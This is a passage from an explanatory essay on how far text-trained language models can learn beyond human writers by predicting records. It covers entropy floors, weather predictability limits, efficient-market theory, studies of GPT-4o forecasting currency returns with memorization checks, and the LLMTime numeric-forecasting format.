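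A model can learn how events go from the records themselves, but it learns analysts' reasoning from text the analysts wrote. If models mostly rely on human reasoning, they could predict the world well while having learned little from records. They could also still outdo any individual, since, as Kulveit points out, GPT-4 was already superhuman in breadth because it modeled the writing of all humanity. But they would be using human methods rather than new ones learned from records.

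Christiano thought that direct prediction and imitating human steps each had advantages. Direct prediction can use tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack, but he thought imitating human steps was more useful for most economically relevant tasks. A model near the limit of prediction would gain almost nothing from the human steps except a little extra computing time. He expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so the balance between the two routes is an empirical question. Kulveit likewise guessed that GPT-4 had learned some smart algorithms independently, because they helped it predict people, and had picked up others that human text already reflected.

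Christiano proposes telling the routes apart by asking the same model to predict the outcomes of news stories in two ways. The stories must be about events after the training cutoff. In one condition, the model predicts the outcome immediately. In the other, it first predicts a person's step-by-step thoughts about what will happen next. If the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

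The result would still be hard to interpret, because writing out the steps also gives the model more computation before it answers. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multistep reasoning unless they could think out loud. Having the model write an equally long text about something else would help control for the extra computation. An immediate answer would also be ambiguous, because a model might carry out human-like steps internally without writing them down.

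Changing the training data would provide a more direct test. Researchers could train one model on news that includes the outcomes but no forecasts or analysis. They could train a second on the same news with the analysis left in, but never train it to predict the outcomes. If the first model predicted new events as well as a model trained on everything, it must have learned mainly from records. Human reasoning in the text was probably enough if the second model matched that performance. Separating the two kinds of text would be difficult in practice, because reporters mix analysis into their stories and general web collections contain both.

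Shared human mistakes would offer another clue. Suppose that on a certain kind of day, a town's forecasters always announce a 60% chance of rain, but it rains on only 45% of those days. A model that only reproduces the forecasters' reasoning will predict 60%, while one that has learned from the rain gauge will predict 45%, which lowers its loss on the readings by about 0.07 bits per day. A prediction of 60% would be good evidence of copying, but 45% is less conclusive because the model might imitate the forecasters and then correct for their bias.

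One could also look for outcomes that nobody has explained. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) imagines doctors writing case histories of a new disease that they do not understand. Bat farmers arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. No medical theory of the disease exists for a model to copy. A weak model might guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but the newsletter argues that a model whose predictions keep improving will at some point build a theory of the disease. A fair test would check whether the model predicts the course of the illness in new patients better than both word association and doctors applying what they know about other infections.

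### Which version stands

The argument succeeds against the claim that Yudkowsky set out to rebut. If the training text contains even one kind of record that people predict less well than the context allows, such as Stockfish games, the loss rewards going beyond human ability. This result is weaker than it may seem, because almost every task leaves room to exceed human ability, including computing digits of pi, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed. A program that computes digits of pi doesn't become superhuman just because its task leaves that room.

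The essay's title goes further by calling GPTs predictors and not imitators. Another reviewer objected that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open what a trained model does. Other defenders of the argument are careful about this distinction. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* explicitly does not claim that a model can learn superhuman chess, since the model's architecture might not allow it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues only that training on human text is not a fundamental limit, not that language models will learn enough to automate science.

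The stronger claim, that training on records gives models abilities the writers lacked, needs evidence from trained models. The models would have to predict new outcomes better than people with the same information, and researchers would have to trace that advantage to the records rather than to human analysis or later training. Even a perfect predictor's advantage over people is limited by how predictable the outcomes are, and for many records it may be small.

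## How much of a record can be predicted at all

Lottery results are among the least predictable records, while anyone who knows the astronomy can predict logs of observed sunrise times almost perfectly. Most records fall somewhere in between. The entropy floor of a record is the best possible predictor's average log loss, given a particular body of information. If Y is the recorded outcome and I is the information, the floor is the conditional entropy H(Y | I).

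The floor for a record depends on what the predictor knows. In the notebook with two coins, knowing which coin was tossed lowered the floor by 0.24 bits per toss. A language model predicts from the earlier text in the document and what it learned in training. A ship's officer who can see the sky has other information, so the floor for the next line of the log is different for him.

### Four sources of unpredictability

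| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the process | Clicks of a Geiger counter | Nothing, as far as physicists know |
| Missing information about the state | A storm offshore that the log doesn't mention | More context |
| Noise in the instrument | A thermometer that fluctuates by 0.2 °C | A better thermometer, which would produce a different record |
| Computation beyond the predictor's means | Output of a random-number program | More computing time or a better method |

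Chance and missing information can look identical in a record. A coin follows the laws of mechanics, so someone who measured the flick of the thumb precisely enough could in principle predict the toss. A predictor that sees only the earlier results still has a loss of 1 bit per toss, the same as if the tosses were truly random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) made the same point about the atmosphere, arguing that if observations cannot show which of several starting states is the true one, there is no basis for choosing among the later states that would follow from them. Adding a sentence about the storm offshore to the text would reduce the minimum loss on the next barometer reading, but no added sentence would reduce it for the Geiger counter, because its readings depend on chance.

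Instrument noise includes only errors that vary unpredictably, since a predictor can learn to correct for a constant one.

Limits on computation don't affect H(Y | I), which assumes a predictor with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues call the randomness that remains for a predictor with limited time "time-bounded entropy", and it can be much larger. For example, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator might expand a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for any predictor with realistic limits on its running time.

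They also trained language models on three simple programs of the same type as Rule 30, each updating a row of 64 cells 48 times. The models saw the starting row and had to predict the final one. The starting row determines the answer, so the entropy floor was zero for all three programs. The models learned Rule 15 quickly, improved steadily on Rule 54 with more training, and made no progress on Rule 30. For Rule 54, a model that worked through the intermediate rows compressed the data worse than one that predicted the final row directly, until the computing budget passed a threshold and it suddenly did better. The floor for a real model can therefore fall as its computing budget grows, even if the record and the context stay the same.

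### The price of a thermometer reading

Suppose a log gives the noon temperature to a tenth of a degree, and a predictor's errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the predictor also estimates σ correctly, its average loss is approximately

log₂(σ√(2πe) / 0.1) bits

The numerator, about 4.13σ, is the effective width of the bell curve. Dividing it by 0.1 gives the effective number of readings the predictor has to choose from.

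A predictor that uses only the seasonal averages for the place might have a σ of 5 °C. Its uncertainty is equivalent to 207 equally likely readings, which gives a loss of 7.7 bits. A good forecast with a σ of 1 °C reduces this to 41 readings and a loss of 5.4 bits. Modeling the weather well enough to make that forecast therefore lowers the loss by 2.3 bits per reading, or 30%.

Most of the remaining 5.4 bits are noise in the last digit. A forecast that is typically off by a degree gives almost no information about the tenths, so all ten digits are about equally likely and the last digit takes 3.3 bits. The other 2.1 bits come from uncertainty about the whole degree.

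Each halving of the forecast error reduces the loss by one bit, until the error approaches the size of the instrument's noise. If a thermometer's readings fluctuate by 0.2 °C, a predictor given the exact air temperature would still have a loss of 3.0 bits.

If the observer starts writing hundredths of a degree, the loss rises by 3.3 bits for both predictors, to 11.0 and 8.7 bits. The record is harder to predict, but understanding the weather still lowers the loss by 2.3 bits.

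A predictor may also save part of the 2.3 bits without much understanding. Suppose that yesterday's reading, shifted a little toward the seasonal average, predicts today's with a σ of 2.5 °C. This rule saves 1 bit, which leaves 1.3 bits for a predictor that knows about winds and fronts.

### How far ahead weather is predictable

The weather is chaotic, meaning that two almost identical states of the atmosphere grow apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. While the difference is small, it grows roughly exponentially. If it doubles every T days, an initial difference e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days.

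Each doubling of the forecast error adds 1 bit to the loss on the thermometer readings. An error of 1 °C grows to 5 °C, the error of the seasonal averages, after 2.3 doublings, which eliminates the forecast's 2.3-bit advantage over them. In practice, the error grows more slowly as it nears that level, so the advantage fades gradually.

Researchers usually estimate the doubling time by running a weather model from two slightly different starting states and treating one run as the truth (Lorenz, 1982). *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the widely quoted two-week limit to a 1966 report, which found a doubling time of five days in an early global model. At that rate, the thermometer forecast would lose its advantage in just under 12 days.

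With a fixed doubling time, though, each halving of the initial error would extend the useful forecast by one doubling time, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2008) explains, so there would be no absolute limit. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed a stricter limit. Errors in small features such as clouds double faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and they spread to the larger features. Each improvement in observations then extends the forecast by less, because the remaining errors are in smaller features and grow faster. If successive halvings added 5 days, 2.5 days, 1.25 days and so on, the total gain could never exceed 10 days. Lorenz estimated that cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

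Later work has mostly supported a limit of about two weeks for day-to-day weather. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, used two global models with grids as fine as 9 km and 3 km. Zhang told Penn State, his university, that the limit was about two weeks on average, while forecasts at the time were reliable for nine or ten days. The study found that cutting the initial uncertainty to a tenth, with a nearly perfect model, would add at most five days. A tenfold cut is 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add at most about a day and a half. Two critics questioned the methods, and the team responded in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

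The role of the smallest features is less certain. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in large features, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest ones, may often limit regional forecasts.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They compared its forecasts for 2020 with what happened and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days. In a subset that they adjusted over a longer period, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. But the adjustments relied on the weather being predicted, so they don't lower the entropy floor for anyone who has only the information from the starting day.

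Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's flaws. In Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, the same starting conditions reduced the four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim still think the atmosphere's large patterns are probably predictable beyond 30 days, although nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using machine-learned models to draw conclusions about the atmosphere. Tiny errors in these models do not grow at the very fast rates seen in physics-based simulations, which the researchers attribute to training data that leave out small, fast features. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts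 were useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version's for only 2.0 days, although the 1-hour version's errors grew more like those in a physics-based simulation. In a much simpler artificial system, models trained on every variable at every time step made forecasts about seven times worse than models trained only on the large, slow variables at longer intervals.

An ideal predictor would never do worse with more detailed data, because it could ignore the extra detail. The drop in skill must therefore come from the trained models and their accumulated errors, not from a higher entropy floor. A model may predict the main features of a record better if the record leaves out details the model would handle badly.

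In these studies, a forecast conventionally counts as useful if the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal norm is at least 0.6. For a Gaussian thermometer reading, a correlation of 0.6 saves −½ log₂(1 − 0.6²), or 0.32 bits, so most of the 2.3-bit advantage is gone by the time a forecast falls to this cutoff. This loss rarely matters in a daily weather log, because the predictor has yesterday's entry. But when a news story mentions the temperature three weeks after the last weather report in the context, the predictor has little to use beyond the season and the climate.

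### What the past tells about the future

A record can contain a great deal of surprise while its past gives very little information about its future. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure that information. Let S(T) be the entropy of T consecutive entries. The predictive information that T past entries give about the next T′ entries is

I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

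The first two terms are the bits needed to encode the past and the future separately, and the last term is the bits needed to encode them together, so the difference is the information they share. If every entry adds a fixed amount of new randomness, that amount cancels out. The shared information grows more slowly than the record, so the fraction of a long record's information that helps predict its future tends toward zero.

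Bialek and colleagues illustrated this with three simulated chains of a billion binary digits each. Total entropy grew almost in proportion to length in all three, but predictive information differed. It stayed constant in the chain with one fixed rule, where only the last digit helped to predict the next. It grew logarithmically in the chain where the strength of the link between neighbors changed from time to time and had to be estimated again. It grew faster, as a power of the length, in the chain that also had many longer-range links to estimate. The researchers saw hints that predictive information in language also grows as a power of the length.

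A log of fair coin tosses has zero predictive information. If the coin's bias is unknown, earlier tosses help to estimate it. For a process with K unknown constants, the predictive information after N observations is roughly (K/2) log₂ N bits. A coin has one such constant, so a log of 1,000 tosses provides about 5 bits of information about future tosses. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the log's total entropy is much larger, at about 880 bits.

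A log of observed tides is almost the reverse. A printed tide table is computed in advance, so it isn't a record in the strict sense. Suppose an idealized tide repeats every 12 hours and gives a different reading at each hour of the cycle. The first reading reveals the phase, which is log₂ 12 or about 3.6 bits of information, and the phase determines every later reading. The log's entropy therefore stays at 3.6 bits however long it gets, and all of that information helps predict later readings.

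The predictive information is small for both logs, but a predictor has much more to gain on the tide log. A predictor that ignored the order of the readings would have a loss of 3.6 bits every hour, while one that tracked the phase would have none after the first reading. Predictive information counts the phase only once because a predictor that hadn't seen the earlier readings could learn it from the first new one. Finding what training rewards also requires comparing the model's current loss with the entropy floor at each entry.

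A server log mixes text that knowledge of the server can help predict with text that it can't. Suppose each line has a fixed format, a random session identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters, and a code showing whether a request succeeded. A new identifier takes 128 bits to encode, and no knowledge of the server can reduce that. When the identifier appears again, the predictor can copy it. If 95% of requests succeed, the code has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. But failures may cluster when a disk is wearing out, so a predictor that infers the disk's condition from recent lines could predict the code in fewer bits. The incentive to model the machine therefore comes from the code, even though a new identifier accounts for almost all of the line's entropy.

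### The part of the surprise that training rewards

The reducible surprise of a record is the model's current average loss minus the lowest average loss it could reach with its information and computing power. A record pushes a model toward modeling the world in proportion to the part of this difference that knowledge of the world would remove, multiplied by how often such records occur, regardless of total entropy. A model that predicts noon temperatures from the season alone could improve by up to 2.3 million bits over a million readings, but a model that already assigns 50% to heads can't improve on a million tosses of a fair coin. Market prices may leave almost as little room for improvement as coin tosses, because traders have already used much of the available information.

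Once a model has learned that all 16 hexadecimal characters are equally likely, new session identifiers still produce a large loss, but the training updates they cause cancel out on average. Finzi and colleagues list randomly generated keys and hashes in configuration files as examples of data that contain almost nothing to learn.

They also estimated how much of the information in web text, chess games and small images is structure that a model can learn, and found that it was a tiny fraction in all three. The images contained the most total information but the least structure. Over 99% of their information was random, such as exact pixel values. Web text contained the most structure. These estimates came from models with at most 160 million parameters, and the researchers expect larger computing budgets to reveal more structure in natural data.

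## What an efficient market leaves to learn from prices

A newspaper's closing share prices are a record, like a barometer reading. Unlike air pressure, a share price depends on people who are trying to predict it. When traders find a clue to the next move, they act on it, which moves the price and makes the clue less useful. An efficient market is one whose prices already reflect a given body of information. That information is then of little use for predicting whether a price will rise or fall next, though it may help a lot in predicting by how much.

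### Three forms of efficiency

The economists Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama developed this idea independently in the 1960s, according to Lo (2007), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis*. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sorted the evidence by the kind of information that prices might reflect:

| Form | Information already in the price | Text that would not help to predict the next move |
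|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | A column of earlier closing prices |
| Semi-strong | All public information | Last month's annual report |
| Strong | All information, public or private | A leaked memo about a merger |

According to Econlib, an economics website, the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis rules out only profits from studying past prices, while the strong form rules out profits even for insiders. Fama did not expect full efficiency to be literally true, but his review found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form.

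Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes how competition produces this result. Traders who see a sign that a share will be worth more buy it, and their buying raises the price until it fully reflects the sign.

Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, a reprint of his 1965 paper, showed that the expected change in a futures price is zero when the price already reflects what traders expect. A wheat futures contract, for example, fixes a price today for wheat delivered in December. If the wheat will be worth $200 a tonne after a drought and $100 otherwise, and traders think the two equally likely, the contract price is $150 a tonne. On Thursday, a weather forecast will either raise the chance of drought to 70% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability, and the price will move to $170 or $130, so the average change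 is zero. If traders had expected the forecast to raise the price on average, they would have bought on Wednesday and raised it then.

In general, let S be the final value of the wheat and I(t) the information available on day t. If the price is P(t) = E[S | I(t)], the expected value of S given that information, then

E[P(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[S | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[S | I(t)] = P(t)

The middle step holds because averaging tomorrow's expectation over everything people might learn overnight gives today's expectation. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. By Samuelson's theorem, successive changes are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property than independence. For example, anyone who knows when the forecast comes out can predict that the wheat price will move $20 up or down on Thursday.

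The argument also assumes a good that people can buy now and sell later. Electricity is expensive to store, so its price can rise every evening without traders removing the pattern.

### Why prices cannot be fully efficient

Research costs money, and nobody would pay for it if prices already reflected everything it could reveal. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. In the model, traders can pay a cost c to observe one part of an asset's return, but nobody can observe the other part. Traders who don't pay try to infer the first part from the price, since informed traders bid the price up when the news is good. They can't infer it exactly because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price may only mean that little of the asset is for sale.

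As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, so paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive, which Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Without the random supply, no such point exists. The price would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and paying would be worthwhile again.

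Grossman and Stiglitz solved one version of the model exactly, with returns that follow a bell curve. When some traders pay and others don't, their equilibrium condition implies that those who pay can predict the return with a lower log loss than those who see only the price, by

a × c / ln 2 bits

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, and 1/a measures, in dollars, how much risk they are willing to carry. If 1/a is $10 million and the information costs $20,000 a month, the price leaves out about 0.003 bits a month. Halving the cost would halve that amount. More random variation in supply would not change it, because more traders would then pay for the information.

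So the model predicts that a market leaves something to learn, and that the amount depends on how much the information costs. A language model may not have that information. For example, investors can buy satellite counts of the cars outside a retailer's shops, but a newspaper's share page doesn't include them.

### What predicting the direction is worth

Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and a predictor gives each of its calls a 51% probability and is right 51% of the time. Compared with a predictor that treats the direction as a coin toss, it saves 0.0003 bits a day, or 0.07 bits over 250 trading days. A good weather forecast saves about 8,000 times as much on a single temperature reading as this predictor does in a day.

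A trader might still value the skill. Someone who could bet 2% of their money at even odds on each daily call would double their money in about 3,500 trading days, or 14 years, before costs. With hundreds of independent bets a day, they would double it much sooner. Log loss doesn't magnify a small advantage this way, because each price counts only as part of the average over all text.

Studies of stock returns usually report R², the share of the variance in returns that the forecasts explain. If returns follow a bell curve, an R² on new data saves −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per return. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu tested machine-learning methods with more than 900 possible predictors. The asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, reports a monthly R² of about 0.33% to 0.40% for neural networks and decision-tree methods. The top of that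 range saves 0.003 bits a month and corresponds to predicting the direction correctly about 52% of the time.

Song (2019), in *Predicting individual stock returns using optimized neural networks*, used the market return and 102 company characteristics to reach a higher monthly R² of 0.80% for US stocks, which still corresponds to only 0.006 bits.

In Gu, Kelly and Xiu's tests, an ordinary linear model with all the predictors forecast returns worse than the simple benchmark, with an R² below zero. Penalizing large coefficients or reducing the number of dimensions raised the R² to about 0.26%. The signal in returns is so weak that a flexible method, including a language model trained on the same records, can easily fit noise instead.

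An efficient market also allows returns that are predictable on average, because investors expect payment for bearing risk. Suppose a share typically moves 1% a day in either direction and gains 0.03% a day on average. Predicting with that average instead of zero saves only 0.0006 bits a day.

### What predicting the size of the move is worth

Fama distinguished the martingale idea from a random walk. In a random walk, each return comes from the same distribution whatever happened before, so the order of past returns is irrelevant, but past returns are still the best guide to the distribution. Efficiency is a weaker condition, because it restricts only the average return traders can expect, and the spread of possible returns can change from day to day.

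Volatility is the standard deviation of returns. Traders can't easily remove a predictable change in volatility, because knowing that a large move is coming doesn't tell them whether to buy or sell. They can buy options, contracts that may pay off when the price moves a long way, but their trading only turns the option's price into a public forecast of volatility.

If returns follow a bell curve with true volatility σ and a model assumes s, its excess loss per return is

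[ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½] / ln 2 bits

Assuming 1% volatility when it is really 2% adds 1.2 bits of loss a day, about 4,000 times what the 51% direction call saves. The opposite error adds only 0.46 bits, because log loss penalizes overconfidence more. Training would soon correct an error this large if volatility never changed, so the lasting gains come from learning when it changes.

Suppose a share's price was $100 yesterday, and half of all days are calm (1% volatility) and half are turbulent (2%). The newspaper prints the closing price to the cent.

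| What the predictor knows | Average loss on the closing price |
|---|---|
| Only that the price is between $50 and $150, with every price equally likely | 13.29 bits |
| Yesterday's price and how common turbulent days are | 9.32 bits |
| Yesterday's price and whether today is turbulent | 9.19 bits |
| The same, with the direction right 51% of the time | 0.0003 bits less |

Most of the improvement comes from starting at yesterday's price, which requires no understanding of business. Knowing whether the day is calm saves another 0.13 bits, over 400 times as much as the direction call. A predictor can infer part of this from recent prices, since large moves tend to follow large moves, and more from knowing about events such as a central bank meeting or an election that afternoon. None of these predictors can eliminate the remaining 9.19 bits.

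Exchange rates show the same contrast. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, reports statistics for nine currencies against the US dollar from 1996 to 2024. The correlation between one month's return and the next ranged from −0.064 to 0.038, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of about 346 months. But annual volatility ranged from 8.2% for the Canadian dollar to 12.4% for the New Zealand dollar. If returns followed a bell curve, a predictor that used the Canadian dollar's volatility for the New Zealand dollar would need 0.32 extra bits a month, roughly 100 times what an R² of 0.4% would save. All nine currencies also had more extreme months than a bell curve would produce, so learning the shape of the distribution would save a little more.

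Price records therefore teach a predictor much more about the distribution of returns than about their direction.

### When a predictor can beat the market price

Market efficiency limits traders who have the information of the day and pay for every trade, but a text predictor isn't in that position. Predicting the direction of 1% moves correctly 51% of the time earns an average of 0.02% a day before trading costs. If buying and selling again costs 0.05%, no trader has a reason to act on the pattern, so it can persist and the text predictor can still use it.

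A fund that trades on a pattern in prices tends to destroy it. Training a model on old prices doesn't change them, so the model can use the same pattern to reduce its loss every time it appears in the data. But the pattern may no longer work on new prices if traders have found it in the meantime.

Prices also can't reflect a calculation that nobody could perform at the time. Song's data begin in 1980, when traders had nothing like today's neural networks. Some predictable patterns in old returns may have been impossible for anyone to detect then, just as a pseudorandom sequence looks random to a predictor without enough computing power. A model trained now could learn those patterns even if the market was efficient in 1980.

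The limit fails most clearly for a model trained on later text. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with an error below 1% for dates before its training cutoff. It did much worse on later dates. Even a memory with a 1% error improves prediction. If the index typically moves 1% a day, guessing yesterday's value is about as accurate, and averaging the two guesses reduces the typical error to 0.71% if their errors are independent. That saves half a bit, about 1,700 times the saving from the 51% direction call.

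Even without memory, an ordinary news story often gives the direction of a price change before the number. After the headline "Shares fall on weak earnings", a predictor doesn't need to forecast whether the price went down. The economic figures alone would help much less. Izadyar found that since 2008, currencies have fallen by an average of 0.05% on days with a release that GPT-4o classed as bad news for them. With annual volatility of 10%, knowing this average saves about 0.005 bits a day.

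### Betting odds and match scores

Bookmakers' odds are prices too. Suppose the closing odds, the last before kick-off, are 2.05 for a Rovers win, 3.70 for a draw and 3.42 for a Town win, so a successful £1 bet on Rovers returns £2.05. Dividing 1 by each of these odds gives 48.8%, 27.0% and 29.2%, which add up to 105% because the bookmaker takes a margin. Dividing each percentage by 1.05 gives chances of 46%, 26% and 28%. The Poisson model gives the same chances with 1.5 expected goals for Rovers and 1.1 for Town.

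If the betting market is efficient, nobody with only public information can predict results much better than these chances do. The odds correspond to a share price, so their next change should be as hard to predict as the share's next move, but the match result can still be quite predictable. Suppose the odds imply that a strong home team has a 75% chance of winning, with 16% for a draw and 9% for a defeat. A predictor that gives every home team the 46%, 26% and 28% above would have an excess loss of 0.27 bits on that match. Knowledge of the teams therefore improves predictions of match results, at least until they are as good as the odds. If the newspaper prints the odds next to the fixture, a predictor can get most of that knowledge by reading them.

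Football forecasters commonly treat closing odds as the standard to beat, which suggests that the odds are accurate. They aren't perfect, though, and in many betting markets, especially horse racing, long shots have won less often than their odds imply. The bookmaker's margin also allows small errors to persist. If Rovers really had a 48% chance, a £1 bet at 2.05 would return 98p on average, so bettors would have no reason to correct the odds. Knowing about that error would save a predictor less than 0.001 bits per match.

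### Tests of language models on returns

Economists have struggled to predict exchange rates since 1983, when Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that models based on economic data often did worse than assuming a random walk. Izadyar tested whether language models could do better, using 174,820 releases of figures such as inflation and employment from 1996 to 2024. For each release, Izadyar gave GPT-4o the figure's name, value and previous value, economists' forecast and the currency, but no date. GPT-4o classified the release as likely to strengthen the currency, weaken it, or have no clear effect. For example, when Canadian output was flat against a forecast of 0.1% growth, GPT-4o classified the release as likely to weaken the Canadian dollar.

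Izadyar scored each currency by subtracting negative releases from positive ones and dividing by all releases over a period of up to five years. Each month, a simulated portfolio bought the two currencies with the highest scores and bet against the two with the lowest. Izadyar measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The abstract reports a ratio above 0.7. The detailed results, for scores covering three to five years and returns since 2001, range from 0.47 to 0.60. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4o.

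A Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would interest many investors, but knowing the portfolio's average return would save only 0.02 bits per monthly return. With scores covering four years, known currency strategies accounted for about a quarter of the return. The rest could be payment for a risk that those strategies miss, so it isn't necessarily evidence against efficiency. Fama warned that tests of efficiency also depend on the assumed model of expected returns. A text predictor would benefit equally whether the rest came from risk or from inefficiency.

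The details fit a market that absorbs bad news faster than good news. The share of positive releases predicted the next month's returns, but the share of negative releases did not. Currencies also moved more on the day of bad news than on the day of good news, and Izadyar suggests this left less of the reaction to bad news to predict.

GPT-4o's training data included text from most of the test period, so Izadyar ran four checks for whether the model was relying on memory. When asked for the year of each release, it was right about 6% of the time and answered 2023 in 72% of cases. The counts suggest that this check left out the US releases, which a model is probably most likely to remember. When asked for the correlation of inflation or unemployment with the next month's currency returns, it gave widely scattered answers that did not center on the true values.

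Another check compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training text ended two years earlier, in September 2021. The gap between the two models' scores did not change significantly after that date. But this comparison used the scores, not the returns, so it shows only that the models kept interpreting the figures similarly.

In the strongest check, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each currency had risen or fallen in each month. A portfolio based on its answers had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 up to October 2023, the model's cutoff, and roughly flat returns afterwards, so the model had evidently memorized some currency moves. But the main strategy tended to do worse when this portfolio did better, so memorized monthly moves are unlikely to explain the main strategy's success.

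GPT-4o may still have benefited from a subtler kind of hindsight. From 2007 onward, economists published evidence that inflation and output help predict exchange rates through their effect on interest rates. GPT-4o's explanations follow similar reasoning, and it could have learned from those papers which economic theory had worked. A trader in 2001 could not have read them. The study also provides little evidence about what a model can learn from price records, since GPT-4o may have learned its interpretations from economists' writing.

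Returns after the cutoff would be more convincing, but Izadyar's data include only 12 months of them, and the study gives no separate statistics for them. A year is far too short anyway, because the statistical significance of a Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would need about 11 years to reach the usual threshold.

Other evidence on returns after the cutoff is mixed. Roy and colleagues describe a comparison by Benhenda in which several models earned high returns before their cutoffs and much lower ones afterwards. A DeepSeek model's returns fell by about 22 percentage points. They also cite FINSABER, a 20-year test in which the advantage of language-model strategies disappeared after researchers corrected for biases, including knowledge of later events.

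Their own paper shows how fragile such results can be. In the first version, the researchers reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for a method that tried to filter out remembered predictions. They had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own. They had also treated test dates about 21 calendar days apart as consecutive days, which inflated every ratio by a factor of about 4.5. After they fixed these errors and a fault in the filter, no version of the filter did better than using all the predictions.

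One way to avoid the long wait is to train models only on text from before each date they have to predict. Roy and colleagues report that He and colleagues did this to predict next-day returns from financial news. These models had Sharpe ratios similar to those of a much larger model trained in the usual way, and He and colleagues concluded that knowledge of later events made only a modest difference in that setting.

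## What text-trained models do with columns of numbers

Language models trained on text can often continue columns of numbers that have a regular pattern, such as monthly airline passengers or hourly electricity use. Share prices are harder to predict because traders have already removed most of the pattern. In zero-shot numeric forecasting, the model receives the beginning of a series and predicts the rest, with no further training on that series or on forecasting in general. A model that succeeds may have learned something about the processes behind the numbers from predicting records, or it may only be good at continuing patterns.

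### From a column to a forecast

LLMTime, which Gruver and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes numbers in a format that suits next-token prediction and uses no question or instructions. A log of noon temperatures on four days, for example, might contain 12.4, 15.0, 17.6 and 20.2 °C.

LLMTime first divides every value by a high percentile of the series, here 20 °C, so that large values don't waste tokens. Most of the results are at or below 1. The few above 1 give the model examples of a number gaining a digit, so it can predict values higher than any in the prompt. The method then keeps a fixed number of decimals, here two, and drops the decimal point, which is redundant when every number has the same precision.

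| Reading | Divided by 20 | Without the point | As GPT-3 receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4 °C | 0.62 | 62 | 6 2 |
| 15.0 °C | 0.75 | 75 | 7 5 |
| 17.6 °C | 0.88 | 88 | 8 8 |
| 20.2 °C | 1.01 | 101 | 1 0 1 |

Commas separate the time steps, so the prompt is "6 2 , 7 5 , 8 8 , 1 0 1 ,". The spaces between digits make GPT-3's tokenizer give each one its own token. LLaMA models don't need the spaces and forecast worse with them.

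The model then continues the text, sampling each token from the probabilities it predicts. Each continuation is one possible future, in which the later values depend on the earlier ones. The researchers draw about 20 continuations and use the median at each time step as the point forecast. If the median for the fifth day is 114, the forecast is 114 × 20 / 100 = 22.8 °C. The spread of the continuations shows how uncertain the forecast is.

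Comparing log loss with statistical methods takes one more conversion. Those methods usually give a probability density, a curve over all possible temperatures, while a language model gives probabilities for strings of digits. Suppose the model gives the first 1 a probability of 0.9, the second 1 a probability of 0.5, the 4 a probability of 0.2, and the closing comma a probability of almost 1. The string "1 1 4" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. It stands for every rescaled value from 1.14 to 1.15, which means every temperature from 22.8 to 23.0 °C. LLMTime spreads the probability evenly over that interval:

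density = 0.09 / 0.2 = 0.45 per °C

If values are divided by a and written with n decimals, the model's probability density is P(digits) × 10ⁿ / a. A density of about 0.44 per °C equals the peak of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.9 °C. An extra decimal makes the interval covered by each string of digits ten times narrower but uses more tokens, and GPT-3's context fit only about 300 observations in this format.

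### The 2023 results

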